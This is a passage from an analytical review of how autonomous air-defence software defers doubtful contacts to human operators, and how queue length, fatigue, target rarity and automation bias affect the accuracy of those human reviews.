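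A crude version of this rule would cut the battery's total errors from 18% to 13%, even if the operator still finishes lapsed cases. The software would defer the same 40% of contacts, except that it would follow its own best guess whenever the operator already has two cases. But it would then decide about six doubtful contacts an hour alone, and about one of those decisions would be an attack on a protected contact that no human has examined. In fraud detection, the equivalent mistake is a blocked card. The weapon could instead hold fire on the doubtful contacts it does not defer, which would avoid those attacks but let more lawful targets through.

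A loss of reliability moves the threshold the other way: when the software makes more errors at the same risk score, it should defer more, provided that the extra risk outweighs the extra congestion. A raid with jamming would bring a surge in volume and a drop in reliability at once, whereas in fraud detection they may come separately. The operator would then have to take on the cases the software can no longer handle when the queue is already long.

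In October 2026, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm published a similar rule for language models that pass doubtful questions to experts. The rule in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) defers an answer when its expected error cost exceeds the marginal cost of deferral, which they prove never falls as the queue lengthens. Their threshold measures accuracy and falls as the backlog grows, while Wang and Rachev's measures risk and rises, but both rules defer less often when the queue is longer. If an error costs 1 and an expert review costs 0.25, then without congestion the rule defers answers that are less than 75% likely to be right. If the queue raises the cost of deferring to 0.5, it defers only those below 50%.

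Unlike Wang and Rachev, Saketos and colleagues do not assume that the reliability of the system's confidence scores is known in advance. The system has to learn it from the experts' answers, which arrive late and cover only the cases it deferred. If it overestimates its accuracy on one kind of case, it stops deferring those cases and never receives the answers that would correct the error. Their algorithm prevents this by using a pessimistic estimate of reliability for any confidence level on which it has little evidence. In tests on mathematical and medical questions, taking account of the queue made a large difference when experts were slow, and none when they cleared every case before the next one arrived. A weapon that defers less during a raid would collect less evidence of its mistakes when conditions are least familiar.

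The KTH model also limits the length of the queue (to eight cases in the main tests). Once the queue is full, the system cannot defer, and the machine's answer stands. This default is reasonable for a chatbot, but in a weapon it would mean that doubtful classifications led directly to attacks when the operator was most overloaded.

### When no threshold is good enough

A threshold that rises with the backlog can keep the queue short only by letting the software take more risks. Wang and Rachev consider a limit on that risk. For each state of reliability, the limit sets the highest threshold the system may use, and so the smallest number of cases it must send to humans. They average this number over the states, weighted by how often each occurs, and compare the result with the reviewers' total capacity.

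Some policy can respect the safety limit and keep the average queue finite if mandatory referrals are below capacity. If they exceed capacity, the queue grows without limit unless the system breaks the safety limit, because respecting that limit means sending operators more cases than they can handle. At a 1% error rate, the battery has 37 mandatory referrals an hour against a capacity of 30. Better control of the threshold cannot close that gap, though a second operator could.

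Because each case lapses after five minutes, the queue stays finite, and the battery applies a default to any case that no human has decided by then. If the default is to attack, or to follow the software's guess, the battery exceeds its limit on mistaken attacks. If the default is to hold fire, it can stay within that limit, but lawful targets escape in proportion to the overload.

Meeting the condition on average is also not enough. Suppose the commander accepts an error rate of 6.7%, which requires 14.5 referrals an hour in normal conditions. During a raid that doubles the traffic and halves the software's sensitivity, the same limit requires 75 an hour. If raids take up a tenth of the time, the average is about 20 an hour, well below the operator's 30, so the system is stable under the theorem. Yet in a one-hour raid, 45 more cases arrive than the operator can handle. Clearing that queue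 by the next morning would be too late to help the airfield, so the battery needs enough capacity for the raid itself.

Both models assume a reviewer who is always right, however long the queue. Wang and Rachev list this as a limitation and suggest that future models let accuracy or speed fall as the backlog grows, as it does with real operators. Older work on queues does not make this assumption. In *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (2010), the chance of a correct decision depends on how long the operator spends on the case. *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (2022) lets the operator choose how thoroughly to examine each case, and the time this takes depends on both that choice and the operator's mental state. An operator with a long queue can then meet every deadline by examining each contact less carefully.

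## How a heavy caseload lowers the quality of human decisions

The queueing figures are based on an operator who spends two minutes on each case, however many are waiting. Suppose the software defers 37 cases an hour, the load for a 1% error rate. To be busy only 80% of the time, the operator would have to finish each review in 78 seconds, and 46% of answers would still miss the five-minute window. If the operator needs 30 seconds to get reoriented and a minute to call the air traffic controller, there is no time for the call, and the operator loses most of the advantage that justified deferring the case.

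Switching between cases adds to the problem. According to *Effects of Mental Workload Manipulation on Electroencephalography Spectrum Oscillation and Microstates*, a study of multitasking in pilots, mental overload makes such switches harder, which can slow reactions and increase errors.

People may also check less without realising it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI tools in everyday work, participants under time pressure prioritised finishing the task over understanding how the AI had produced its output. Some deliberately checked less, while others did not notice at the time that they were. The stakes were far lower than in air defence, but if the same holds there, a commander cannot rely on operators to report that their reviews have become too short.

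### One operator and four armed drones

The best-documented military experiment on how caseload affects decision quality used four simulated drones, and its waiting times appear in the previous section. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, by Cummings and Mitchell, reports how well the 12 participants performed. The simulation ran at about four times the speed of a real mission. The quieter session had seven unexpected events, which came one at a time. The busier session had 13, some of which came in groups of two or three within a minute.

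The decision support came in four versions. The manual version listed targets and deadlines in a table, and the passive version showed the same information as a colour-coded timeline. The active version warned of bottlenecks, and the "super-active" version carried out attacks unless the operator vetoed them.

Participants scored points for destroying the right targets and checking the damage, and lost points for mistakes such as attacking the wrong target. In the quieter session, scores did not differ significantly between the four versions. Scores generally fell in the busier session, and fell most with the active version.

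The mistaken attacks are more relevant to deferral than the scores. During each session, operators received messages that certain targets were no longer to be attacked. Despite these messages, they attacked one such target across all the quieter sessions and seven across the busier ones. Each person nominally had two chances to make this mistake in the quieter session and three in the busier one, so the rate rose from about 4% to 19%, while the number of unexpected events less than doubled. These rates are rough because the number of chances depended on where each operator had sent the drones, but the difference between the sessions was statistically significant.

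Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, report that many people who used the active and passive versions watched the timeline and rarely looked at the map. Some flew drones through threat areas shown on the map. Others tried to fire because the timeline showed that an attack was due, then found that the drone was circling a different target. Participants scored lower the longer their drones waited because nobody had noticed that they needed attention (correlation −0.89). The correlation between score and time spent waiting in a queue was weaker (−0.59). These figures suggest that losing track of the drones did more damage than the queue, though they do not prove that either kind of waiting caused the low scores.

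Automating the routine work did not free as much attention as the designers expected. Operators of the super-active version had less to do, but they answered commanders' questions about as slowly as those with the manual version, and more slowly than the passive and active groups. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that operators needed extra mental effort to follow events they no longer took part in. The super-active group also seemed to make more mistaken attacks than the passive and active groups, possibly because of automation bias, but the numbers were too small to be sure.

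Some operators in the busier session reached what Cummings and Mitchell call cognitive saturation, meaning they could no longer combine information from several sources or put their tasks in the right order. One coped by concentrating on two drones at a time, but missed three targets and let one drone stray slightly into a danger area. Another tried to manage all four at once, left a drone circling for nearly five minutes, missed six targets and sent a drone through a danger area. For the battery's operator, the first and better strategy would mean examining some contacts properly and leaving the rest to the default, so its safety would depend on how safe the default is.

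The effect of tempo is more reliable than the comparisons between versions, because every participant worked at both tempos. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, put the limit for this kind of mission at five drones per operator. They also cite an experiment in which operators could control up to 12 cruise missiles, because the missiles were almost fully automated.

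### Recent studies of drone operators

Newer experiments have used larger fleets, mostly in civilian settings. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) asked six experienced drone pilots to supervise simulated building inspections through a mixed-reality headset. Each pilot worked with five, 10 and 15 drones. Three times per session, the researchers paused the simulation, hid the display and asked the pilots what the drones were doing.

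| Drones | Awareness of drone status (out of 1) | Workload rating (out of 10) | Inspection points covered per drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 4.2 | 39.6 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 5.8 | 38.2 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 6.3 | 32.1 |

When the number of drones rose from five to 10, the pilots' awareness of drone status fell by about a quarter, but the work done per drone hardly changed, so a supervisor who looked only at output would have missed the loss. An air-defence operator might likewise clear cases at a steady rate while understanding less and less about each one. With 15 drones, some pilots stopped trying to improve the plan and mostly reacted to alerts. The study tested only six people, too few to locate the limit precisely, and an inspection drone that loses its GPS signal poses a simpler problem than an aircraft that does not answer.

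Military field trials also suggest that people can keep a system running while overloaded. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex operations, cites studies from a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In those studies, one person could supervise 100 robots of different types, but the supervisor's measured workload repeatedly crossed a threshold for overload.

Sudden changes in workload may matter as well as its level. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) recruited 34 people online and showed them seven-second clips of drone swarms. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants had to say what colour it was. When the swarm grew by eight or more drones from one clip to the next, accuracy tended to be lower than when its size had not changed. When the swarm shrank slightly, participants tended to report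 a higher workload than those who had been watching a swarm of that size all along. The task measures only how well people track moving dots, but if the results carry over to air defence, operators would be least accurate at the start of a raid and would still feel some of the strain as the raid began to ease.

### Fatigue as cases accumulate

Haste depends on how many cases arrive per hour, while fatigue depends on how many the operator has already handled. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built fatigue into the deferral rule with a method called FALCON. It treats human accuracy, w, as a curve that rises while the person warms up and then falls. If ρ is the number of cases the person has handled, the curve is:

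- up to the peak: w = w₀ + (w_peak − w₀)(ρ/ρ_peak)²
- after the peak: w = w_base + (w_peak − w_base)/(1 + e^(k(ρ − ρ_mid)))

Here w₀ is the starting accuracy, w_peak the highest and w_base the lowest. Accuracy peaks after ρ_peak cases and declines most steeply at ρ_mid, and k sets how abrupt the decline is. With one set of example values from the paper and a session of 100 cases, a person starts at 90% accuracy and approaches 100% after five cases. Accuracy then falls to 85% after about 38 cases and 73% after 60. An operator who followed this curve would fall to 85% after two hours and 35 minutes at 14.5 cases an hour, and after an hour at 37 cases an hour.

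Under this model, each deferred case makes the operator slightly less accurate on every later one. FALCON therefore learns a policy for the whole session instead of judging each case separately. Its inputs are the current case and the number already deferred, its reward is the number of correct decisions, and it must keep the operator's share of cases within set limits. It can then defer a hard case when the operator is fresh but decide an equally hard one itself when the operator is tired.

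Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on image-classification tasks, including everyday photographs and slides of colon tissue. On the photographs, FALCON's accuracy, averaged over different shares of human work, beat that of the best older method by 0.8 percentage points when the human's accuracy stayed high and by 5.0 points when it fell rapidly. Splitting the work between human and machine was better than giving all of it to either one when the human tired at a normal or rapid rate, but not when the human's accuracy stayed nearly constant.

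These results show what would follow from such fatigue, but not that real experts tire in this way, because a computer drew the "human" answers at random, with an error rate set by the curve. Every deferred case tired the simulated expert equally, however hard it was, and the expert did not recover until the next session. Zhang and colleagues made one comparison with real data, from a study of mammogram readers whose detection of cancers fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, with no warm-up phase. FALCON still outperformed the other methods at this rate of decline, but the answers were again simulated.

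Mou and colleagues, whose method adjusts deferral to the expert's recent record, came closer to testing real people. They replayed three people's answers from a photograph-labelling task in the original order. Their method raised the accuracy of the human-machine team by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points over a rule that ignored time, though the smallest gain could have been chance. Most of the benefit came from knowing each person's usual pattern over a session. In the simulated tests, removing all feedback about recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. A military could learn such patterns from exercises, but one learned in a quiet exercise might not hold in a raid.

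### Finding the best deferral rate

If accuracy falls as the caseload rises, deferring more cases eventually causes more errors than it prevents. To find where this happens in the running example, suppose the operator is right 95% of the time at up to 20 cases an hour, and accuracy falls by one percentage point for each extra case per hour. Suppose also that half of the 60 contacts are lawful targets, both kinds of error count equally, and late answers are ignored.

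| Share deferred | Cases an hour | Operator's accuracy | Software's errors per hour | Operator's errors per hour | Total errors per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | – | 9.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 24% | 14.5 | 95% | 4.0 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| 33% | 20 | 95% | 2.7 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| 36% | 21.7 | 93% | 2.4 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| 50% | 30 | 85% | 1.2 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| 62% | 37 | 78% | 0.6 | 8.2 | 8.8 |

(Rounding means that some rows do not add up exactly.)

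Total errors are lowest at 20 cases an hour, where the operator's accuracy starts to fall. The software has about a 20% chance of being wrong on the next case it could defer, and the operator has only a 6% chance. But deferring that case would also make the operator one percentage point less accurate on the other 20, which adds 0.2 expected errors. Deferring it would therefore result in 0.26 expected errors, compared with 0.20 if the software decided alone. Deferring an extra case can increase total errors even when the operator is much better at it than the software.

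At 62% deferral, the system makes almost as many errors as with no deferral, but the operator makes more than nine in ten of them. If the commander looked only at the software's errors, the system would seem to have improved from 9.5 errors an hour to 0.6.

This result depends on the assumed decline in accuracy. If accuracy stayed at 95% whatever the load, total errors would keep falling until the software deferred about 67% of contacts, where they would reach 2.4 an hour. If accuracy fell half as fast beyond 20 cases an hour, the best deferral rate would rise only from 33% to 37%. If the decline started at 10 cases an hour instead of 20, the best rate would be 26%, with 5.4 errors an hour. In this example, knowing the caseload at which the operator's accuracy starts to fall is therefore more useful than knowing exactly how fast it falls afterwards. Militaries could measure this in exercises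 by varying the number of cases and comparing the operators' answers with the known identity of each contact.

### When the operator has too little to do

Deferring very few cases can also lead to errors, because people become bored and inattentive when their work demands too little. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* describes the relation between workload and performance as an inverted U, with the best performance at moderate workloads. On long watches, people tend to become less alert and accurate, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

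The four-drone experiment does not settle how serious this is for weapon operators. Users of the super-active version understood the current situation best, though they were no better at predicting what would happen next. Mitchell and colleagues had expected that version to reduce situation awareness through boredom and complacency. But half an hour with four drones is much busier than a night shift at a quiet airfield, where boredom could still be a problem.

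Each deferral prompts the operator, so even an inattentive operator may be of some use. At a deferral rate of 10%, the battery's operator gets six cases an hour, and the software alone would get about 45% of them wrong. If boredom cut the operator's accuracy from 95% to 75%, total errors would rise from 7.1 to 8.3 an hour, still fewer than the 9.5 with no deferral. This assumes that the operator notices the prompt and answers in time.

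Lack of practice may do more harm in the long run. *I think, therefore I hit* (Hamann, Schön and Carstengerdes, 2026) notes that people usually keep physical skills for years but lose cognitive skills much faster without regular training. It adds that drone operators do not yet have training rules like those for pilots. If the software deferred only 1% of contacts, the battery's operator would have about five cases to decide in an eight-hour shift, too few to stay in practice without regular exercises.

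Software that rarely defers also collects little evidence about the operator. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that has stopped deferring to a tired expert cannot detect when the expert has recovered, so they suggest deferring a case occasionally to check. In a battery, these cases would also give the operator some practice before a raid, when the caseload could rise several times over within minutes.

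## Why operators come to expect that a deferred case can be approved

A rested operator with time for every case may still approve nearly all of them. If almost every deferred contact is a lawful target, the operator can reasonably expect the next one to be lawful too, and want strong evidence before refusing. More staff or longer breaks would not change this tendency, because it comes from the mix of cases and from how the operator weighs wrongly approving a case against wrongly refusing one.

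### Two detectors in series

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed flight decks, factories and power-plant control rooms in which an automatic monitor alerts a human. They used signal detection theory, which separates a detector's sensitivity (d′) from its criterion, the amount of evidence it requires to give one answer rather than the other. Two operators with the same d′ can refuse very different shares of attacks if their criteria differ.

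Signal detection theory suits this problem because the same measures apply to a human, a machine or the two together, as *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) points out. The theory normally assumes that every case belongs to one of two separate categories. This oversimplifies weapon decisions, because whether attacking a bomber is lawful can depend on what is underneath it.

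In the battery, the operator is the second detector, after the software, so the operator's criterion has to suit cases that the software has already filtered.

### How the mix of cases changes the criterion

The example so far has assumed that half of the battery's contacts are protected. Suppose instead that a war has driven away most civil traffic and only 5% of contacts are protected. The software still defers contacts that score between 0.5 and 1.5, which make up 24% of each kind, so the operator still receives 14.5 cases an hour. A protected contact now appears among them about every 83 minutes, and an operator who approves everything is right 95% of the time.

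Suppose also that the operator judges each case on separate evidence, such as a call to the air traffic controller, with a d′ of 1.5. On a scale where the evidence for protected contacts centres on 0 and the evidence for lawful targets centres on 1.5, the best rule is to approve when the evidence x satisfies

x > d′/2 + ln[w·p/(1 − p)]/d′.

Here p is the share of contacts that are protected, and w is how many times worse a wrongful attack is than a wrongful refusal. Lawful targets are 19 times as common as protected contacts, so if the two errors are equally bad (w = 1), the operator should refuse only when the evidence is more than 19 times as likely to come from a protected contact as from a lawful target.

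| How much worse a wrongful attack counts | Protected contacts refused | Lawful targets refused | Answers that are right | One wrongful approval every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Approves everything) | 0% | 0% | 95.0% | 83 minutes |
| Equally bad | 11% | 0.3% | 95.2% | 93 minutes |
| 5 times | 44% | 5% | 92% | 2.5 hours |
| 19 times | 77% | 23% | 77% | 6 hours |
| 100 times | 97% | 64% | 39% | 44 hours |

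An operator who minimises the number of errors refuses only 11% of protected contacts. If half of the cases were protected, the same operator would refuse 77% of protected contacts.

The incentive to examine cases carefully is also weak. Compared with approving everything, the error-minimising operator prevents one error in every 28 hours on duty, and needs more than 13 hours of examination to do so. An operator who counts a wrongful attack as 19 times worse than refusing a lawful target refuses between five and six lawful targets for every protected contact. A commander who graded operators on their share of right answers would judge this operator much less competent. These incentives can therefore lead to near-automatic approval even when operators are neither lazy nor too trusting of the machine. The approval rate alone would not distinguish near-automatic approval from examination of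 every case, because the error-minimising operator examines every case and still approves 99% of them.

Approval becomes even more automatic when the evidence is weaker. An operator who minimises errors refuses fewer than 1% of protected contacts at a d′ of 1, and half of them at a d′ of about 2.4.

Deferral can then increase attacks on protected contacts. With a single cut at 1 and no operator, the software attacks 16% of them. With deferral, it attacks 6.7% by itself and the error-minimising operator approves attacks on another 21%, for a total of 28%. Total errors still fall by half, because far fewer lawful targets escape.

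Making the software more cautious would not help this operator. Suppose the designer raises the top of the band from 1.5 to 2.5, so that the software attacks alone only when it is surer. The caseload rises to more than 36 an hour, beyond what one person can handle, and the share of protected contacts among the deferred cases falls to 2.5%. The operator adjusts to the new mix and refuses only 4% of them. Even if the operator could keep up, the battery would attack about 29% of protected contacts, slightly more than before. This is partly because the operator knows the overall mix but ignores each contact's score.

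Software could also adjust to the wartime mix of contacts. If it weighted both kinds of error equally, it would defer only about two cases an hour, nearly half of them protected. But it would also attack about half of all protected contacts without human review, so a designer who feared mistaken attacks would probably leave the deferral band unchanged.

### Experiments on rare targets

Real people shift their criterion in the same direction as the ideal decision-maker in this calculation, but usually less far. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner started this line of research with *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), an experiment in which volunteers looked for tools among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Wolfe's group later found that misses in X-ray images of luggage rose from 20% when half of the bags contained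 a target to 46% when 2% did.

People miss very rare items even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An operator might likewise stay alert to airliners but miss an air ambulance that appears only once a month.

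The best summary of this research is *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion moved towards answering "absent" by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity did not change reliably. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, a sign of possible publication bias, so the true average shift is probably smaller.

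Researchers have disagreed about whether this matters outside the laboratory. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff replicated the effect with young adults, who missed 10% of targets when half of the images contained one and 31% when 2% did. A second group, who could press a key to take back their previous answer, missed 4% and 10%, and the effect of rarity was no longer statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often noticed the target but had already pressed the usual key. They doubted that this would explain the errors of radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, whereas the participants spent under three seconds on an image.

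Unhurried professionals seem to be affected too. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes an experiment that added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. About 1% of the scans in that period showed cancer, and the 14 radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 scans in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. False alarms were somewhat less common in the clinic (20% against 27%), as expected if the radiologists used a stricter criterion there, but that difference could have been due to chance.

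The laboratory and the clinic differed in more than the share of cancers, since the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study. The error rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic, so a change of criterion may not explain the whole gap. At 1% prevalence, a reader with a d′ of 1.4 who minimised total errors would miss more than 99% of cancers. The radiologists missed far fewer, evidently because they treated a missed cancer as much worse than a false alarm. A battery operator would probably also treat firing on an airliner as much worse than wrongly holding fire, so the figure of 11% of protected contacts refused is more a warning about incentives than a forecast.

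Training does not seem to remove the effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that screeners also miss rare targets, and Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices.

Feedback seems to matter more. In the meta-analysis, the shift was larger when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that a long run of confirmed "absent" answers teaches people how rare targets are. In some sorting experiments without feedback, people instead counted more borderline items as belonging to a category as its members became rarer. An operator in combat seldom learns what a contact was, so the shift towards approval could be weaker than in the laboratory. An exercise that copied the wartime mix of cases and scored each answer immediately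 might teach the habit more effectively than combat.

Operators can also keep a criterion after the conditions that produced it have changed. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which a short burst of common targets, with feedback, made people readier to report targets during a later long run of rare ones. (Planted test cases rely on a similar idea.) The reverse effect would be dangerous for the battery. If civil flights resumed and half of the deferred cases were protected again, an operator who kept the error-minimising wartime criterion would approve 6.4 wrongful attacks an hour, compared with 1.6 for one who adjusted.

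Commanders can try to use rewards to change how operators weigh errors, but rewards may not be enough. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal. But when the rarer targets carried the higher rewards, frequency had a stronger effect than reward.

### Rare reasons to hold fire

The rare item in these searches is a reason to act, whereas the battery's operator has to notice a rare reason not to act. The closest laboratory equivalent is a shooting task in which most figures are enemies. In *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance*, soldiers had to fire at frequent targets and hold fire on rare ones. They wrongly fired on about 40% of the rare ones, whether or not they had done a mentally tiring task beforehand.

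People may choose a strategy to suit the mix of cases. *Go-stimuli proportion influences response strategy in a sustained attention to response task* argues that responding quickly pays off when most cases call for a response, while checking first pays off when many do not. It cites a simulated firearms task with 89% enemies in one condition and 11% in another. *Perceptual decoupling in the sustained attention to response task is unlikely* (Bedi, Russell and Helton, 2024) argues against another explanation, that people's attention drifts and they never register what they are looking at, which makes an overly lenient criterion the more likely cause. Since these tasks demand near-instant reactions, the 40% is weak evidence about the error rate of an operator with two minutes per case.

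Frequent false alarms may add to the problem. For an operator trying to protect airliners, each deferral works as an alarm that the contact may be protected, and in the wartime example 95% of these alarms are false. Research on medical software suggests how operators might respond. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that doctors accept fewer recommendations when the software produces many of them. It also cites a study of three radiology departments, where radiologists in two departments stopped using AI findings because weighing them was so tiring. Radiologists can ignore advice and carry on with their work, but an operator who ignores a deferral leaves the contact to the default, so approving may be the easiest way to get rid of the alarm.

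### What the deferral message conveys

In the example, the software defers the same share of protected contacts as of lawful targets, so a deferral is no evidence of which kind a contact is. The software's probability estimate carries some information, but only if it accounts for the current mix of contacts. The 60% estimate in the opening case assumed that half of all contacts were hostile. When 95% are, a contact with the same score has a 97% chance of being hostile. Operators who found this out would learn to discount the software's uncertain estimates.

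Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, ran an early test of what to tell people when a model defers to them. They showed 198 people 80 images from wildlife cameras and asked whether an animal was present. A model had deferred every image, and the researchers chose the images so that its guesses were right half the time. Some images came with a note that the model had deferred, some with its guess, some with both and some with neither.

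People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the message made people concentrate harder, though they did not measure effort. Showing the model's guess lowered accuracy overall, from 60.2% to 57.8%. On images the model got wrong, people who saw only its guess were right 42% of the time, compared with about 51% under the other conditions. Correct guesses raised accuracy less than wrong guesses lowered it, because people already tended to agree with the model when it was right.

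The note helped only slightly. If people favoured neither answer, it raised d′ from about 0.4 to 0.6, and an operator with a d′ of 0.6 who wanted to minimise errors would approve almost every case in the wartime mix. Bondi and colleagues also doubted that their specific results would hold for other data, uses or levels of expertise.

A larger study with professionals gave a less encouraging result. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat hospital patients with breathing failure, which could have any combination of three causes. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions, while the other saw "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to mislead. Clinicians in the second group first had to confirm they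 understood that this message did not mean the condition was absent.

| On the predictions likely to mislead | Treatment decisions that were right | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferral prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. So the clinicians did not behave as they had without AI, although simulations of deferral usually assume people will. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean the condition was absent, or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to other causes. In an exploratory comparison, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 among those who had, so practice may help. But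 the experienced group also contained more physicians and older clinicians, which could explain the difference.

The two studies are compatible because they made different comparisons. Bondi and colleagues compared deferred images with and without a note, while Jabbour and colleagues compared deferral with having no AI at all, and left some of the AI's other predictions on display. For a weapon, the direction of the bias may depend on what the display normally reports, though neither study tested this. If it usually marks threats, an operator could take a deferral to mean that there is no threat, and refuse. If it usually marks protected contacts, the operator could take the same message to mean that there is no objection, and might approve.

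Deferral can also change how people treat the machine's advice on other cases. Wolczynski and colleagues gave 455 people eight financial decisions with AI advice. For one group, the AI withheld its advice on two of the first six, chosen at random, after telling participants that it would advise only when that was useful. On the last two decisions, where everyone received advice, people who rated themselves as expert switched to the AI's recommendation 53% of the time if it had sometimes withheld advice and 38% if it had not. Among the others, acceptance was lower when the AI had sometimes withheld advice (68%, against 73%), but that difference could have been chance. Since the AI's advice was always sound, the experiment cannot show whether the self-rated experts would also have accepted more bad advice. If they would, a confident operator could be less likely to question an attack recommendation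 from a weapon that sometimes defers.

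## Whether operators approve by reflex: the experiments

An operator who examines every case may still approve nearly all of them, so evidence of reflexive approval has to come from the cases that should have been refused. If the operator approves attacks on protected contacts at the same rate as attacks on lawful targets, the examination adds nothing. It contributes more as the gap between the two rates, which d′ measures, gets wider.

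A gap of zero can mean that the operator did not look at the evidence, or that the operator looked hard at evidence that could not settle the question. In many experiments, researchers therefore ask people for their own answer first, then show them a recommendation and let them change their answer.

Records from real operations could rarely support this test. In the wartime example, an operator meets only about six protected contacts in an eight-hour shift. An operator who refuses 40% of protected contacts would still approve all six on about one shift in 20. The military would also have to find out afterwards what each contact was. In an experiment, the researchers already know the right answers and can include as many wrong recommendations as they need.

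Automation bias can cause errors of commission, in which an operator follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which an operator fails to act because the machine raised no alert. In the battery, an operator would make the first kind of error by approving an attack on an airliner that the software had labelled hostile, and the second by failing to stop an attack that the software had begun without deferring to the operator. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting correct machine advice. It is not always safer, because the correct advice may be to hold fire, as it was, by some accounts, aboard the USS Vincennes in 1988.

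Studies in this area also calculate their percentages from different sets of cases. Someone who would have answered "hostile" anyway agrees with the machine without following it. As *Measurement of Trust in Automation* explains, some researchers therefore measure compliance only in cases where the person's first answer differs from the machine's. Others calculate it as a share of all cases, which can make the same behaviour look half as common or less.

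### Choosing a missile

An early military test concerned the Tactical Tomahawk, a US cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain asked 64 engineering students which of several missiles to send to a newly discovered target. After about an hour and a half of training and a quiz they had to pass, the students each solved two problems on paper while a fellow student timed them with a stopwatch. In one problem, symbols ranked the three possible missiles by how well they fitted the target. For half of the students, that problem also included intelligence that the ranking algorithm could not take into account, which made its first choice wrong.

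The rankings made the students faster but no more accurate overall. Students with rankings chose the wrong missile more often when the top-ranked one was wrong (p = 0.024). They spent no more time on wrong rankings than on right ones, which suggests that many did not notice the conflict with the intelligence.

That comparison does not isolate automation bias, because the problems with a wrong ranking also contained an extra fact to consider and may have been harder. A better test compares people who get wrong advice with people who get none. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) reports such a comparison for a simulated air traffic task in which people had to spot aircraft on conflicting courses. They made more errors when the aid was wrong than when they had no aid, and fewer when it was right.

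Cummings and Guerlain decided that their next prototype would list the missiles that could reach the target without ranking them. Their experiment does not show how readily people approve an attack, because the students were choosing how to carry out one that someone else had ordered.

### Identifying aircraft

The largest experiment comes closer to the battery operator's task. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five untimed practice rounds, they identified ten aircraft, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then recommended an answer, and participants could switch to it. The researchers chose at random whether the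 recommendation was right.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. But random advice contradicts the first answer only about half the time, and few people have reason to abandon an answer that the adviser has just confirmed. They may therefore have switched in as many as 46% of the rounds in which the advice disagreed with them.

Among people advised by the AI, the estimated chance of switching answers was 20% for those who knew least about AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion to AI in the first group, automation bias in the second and better judgment in the third. The switching rate is only indirect evidence for that, since it counts switches to right and wrong answers alike. Participants also had little reason to trust their own answers, since they got an average of 2.65 of the five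 practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing. Telling them that the algorithm had undergone "extensive testing and training", instead of that it was still being tested, raised switching by less than two percentage points.

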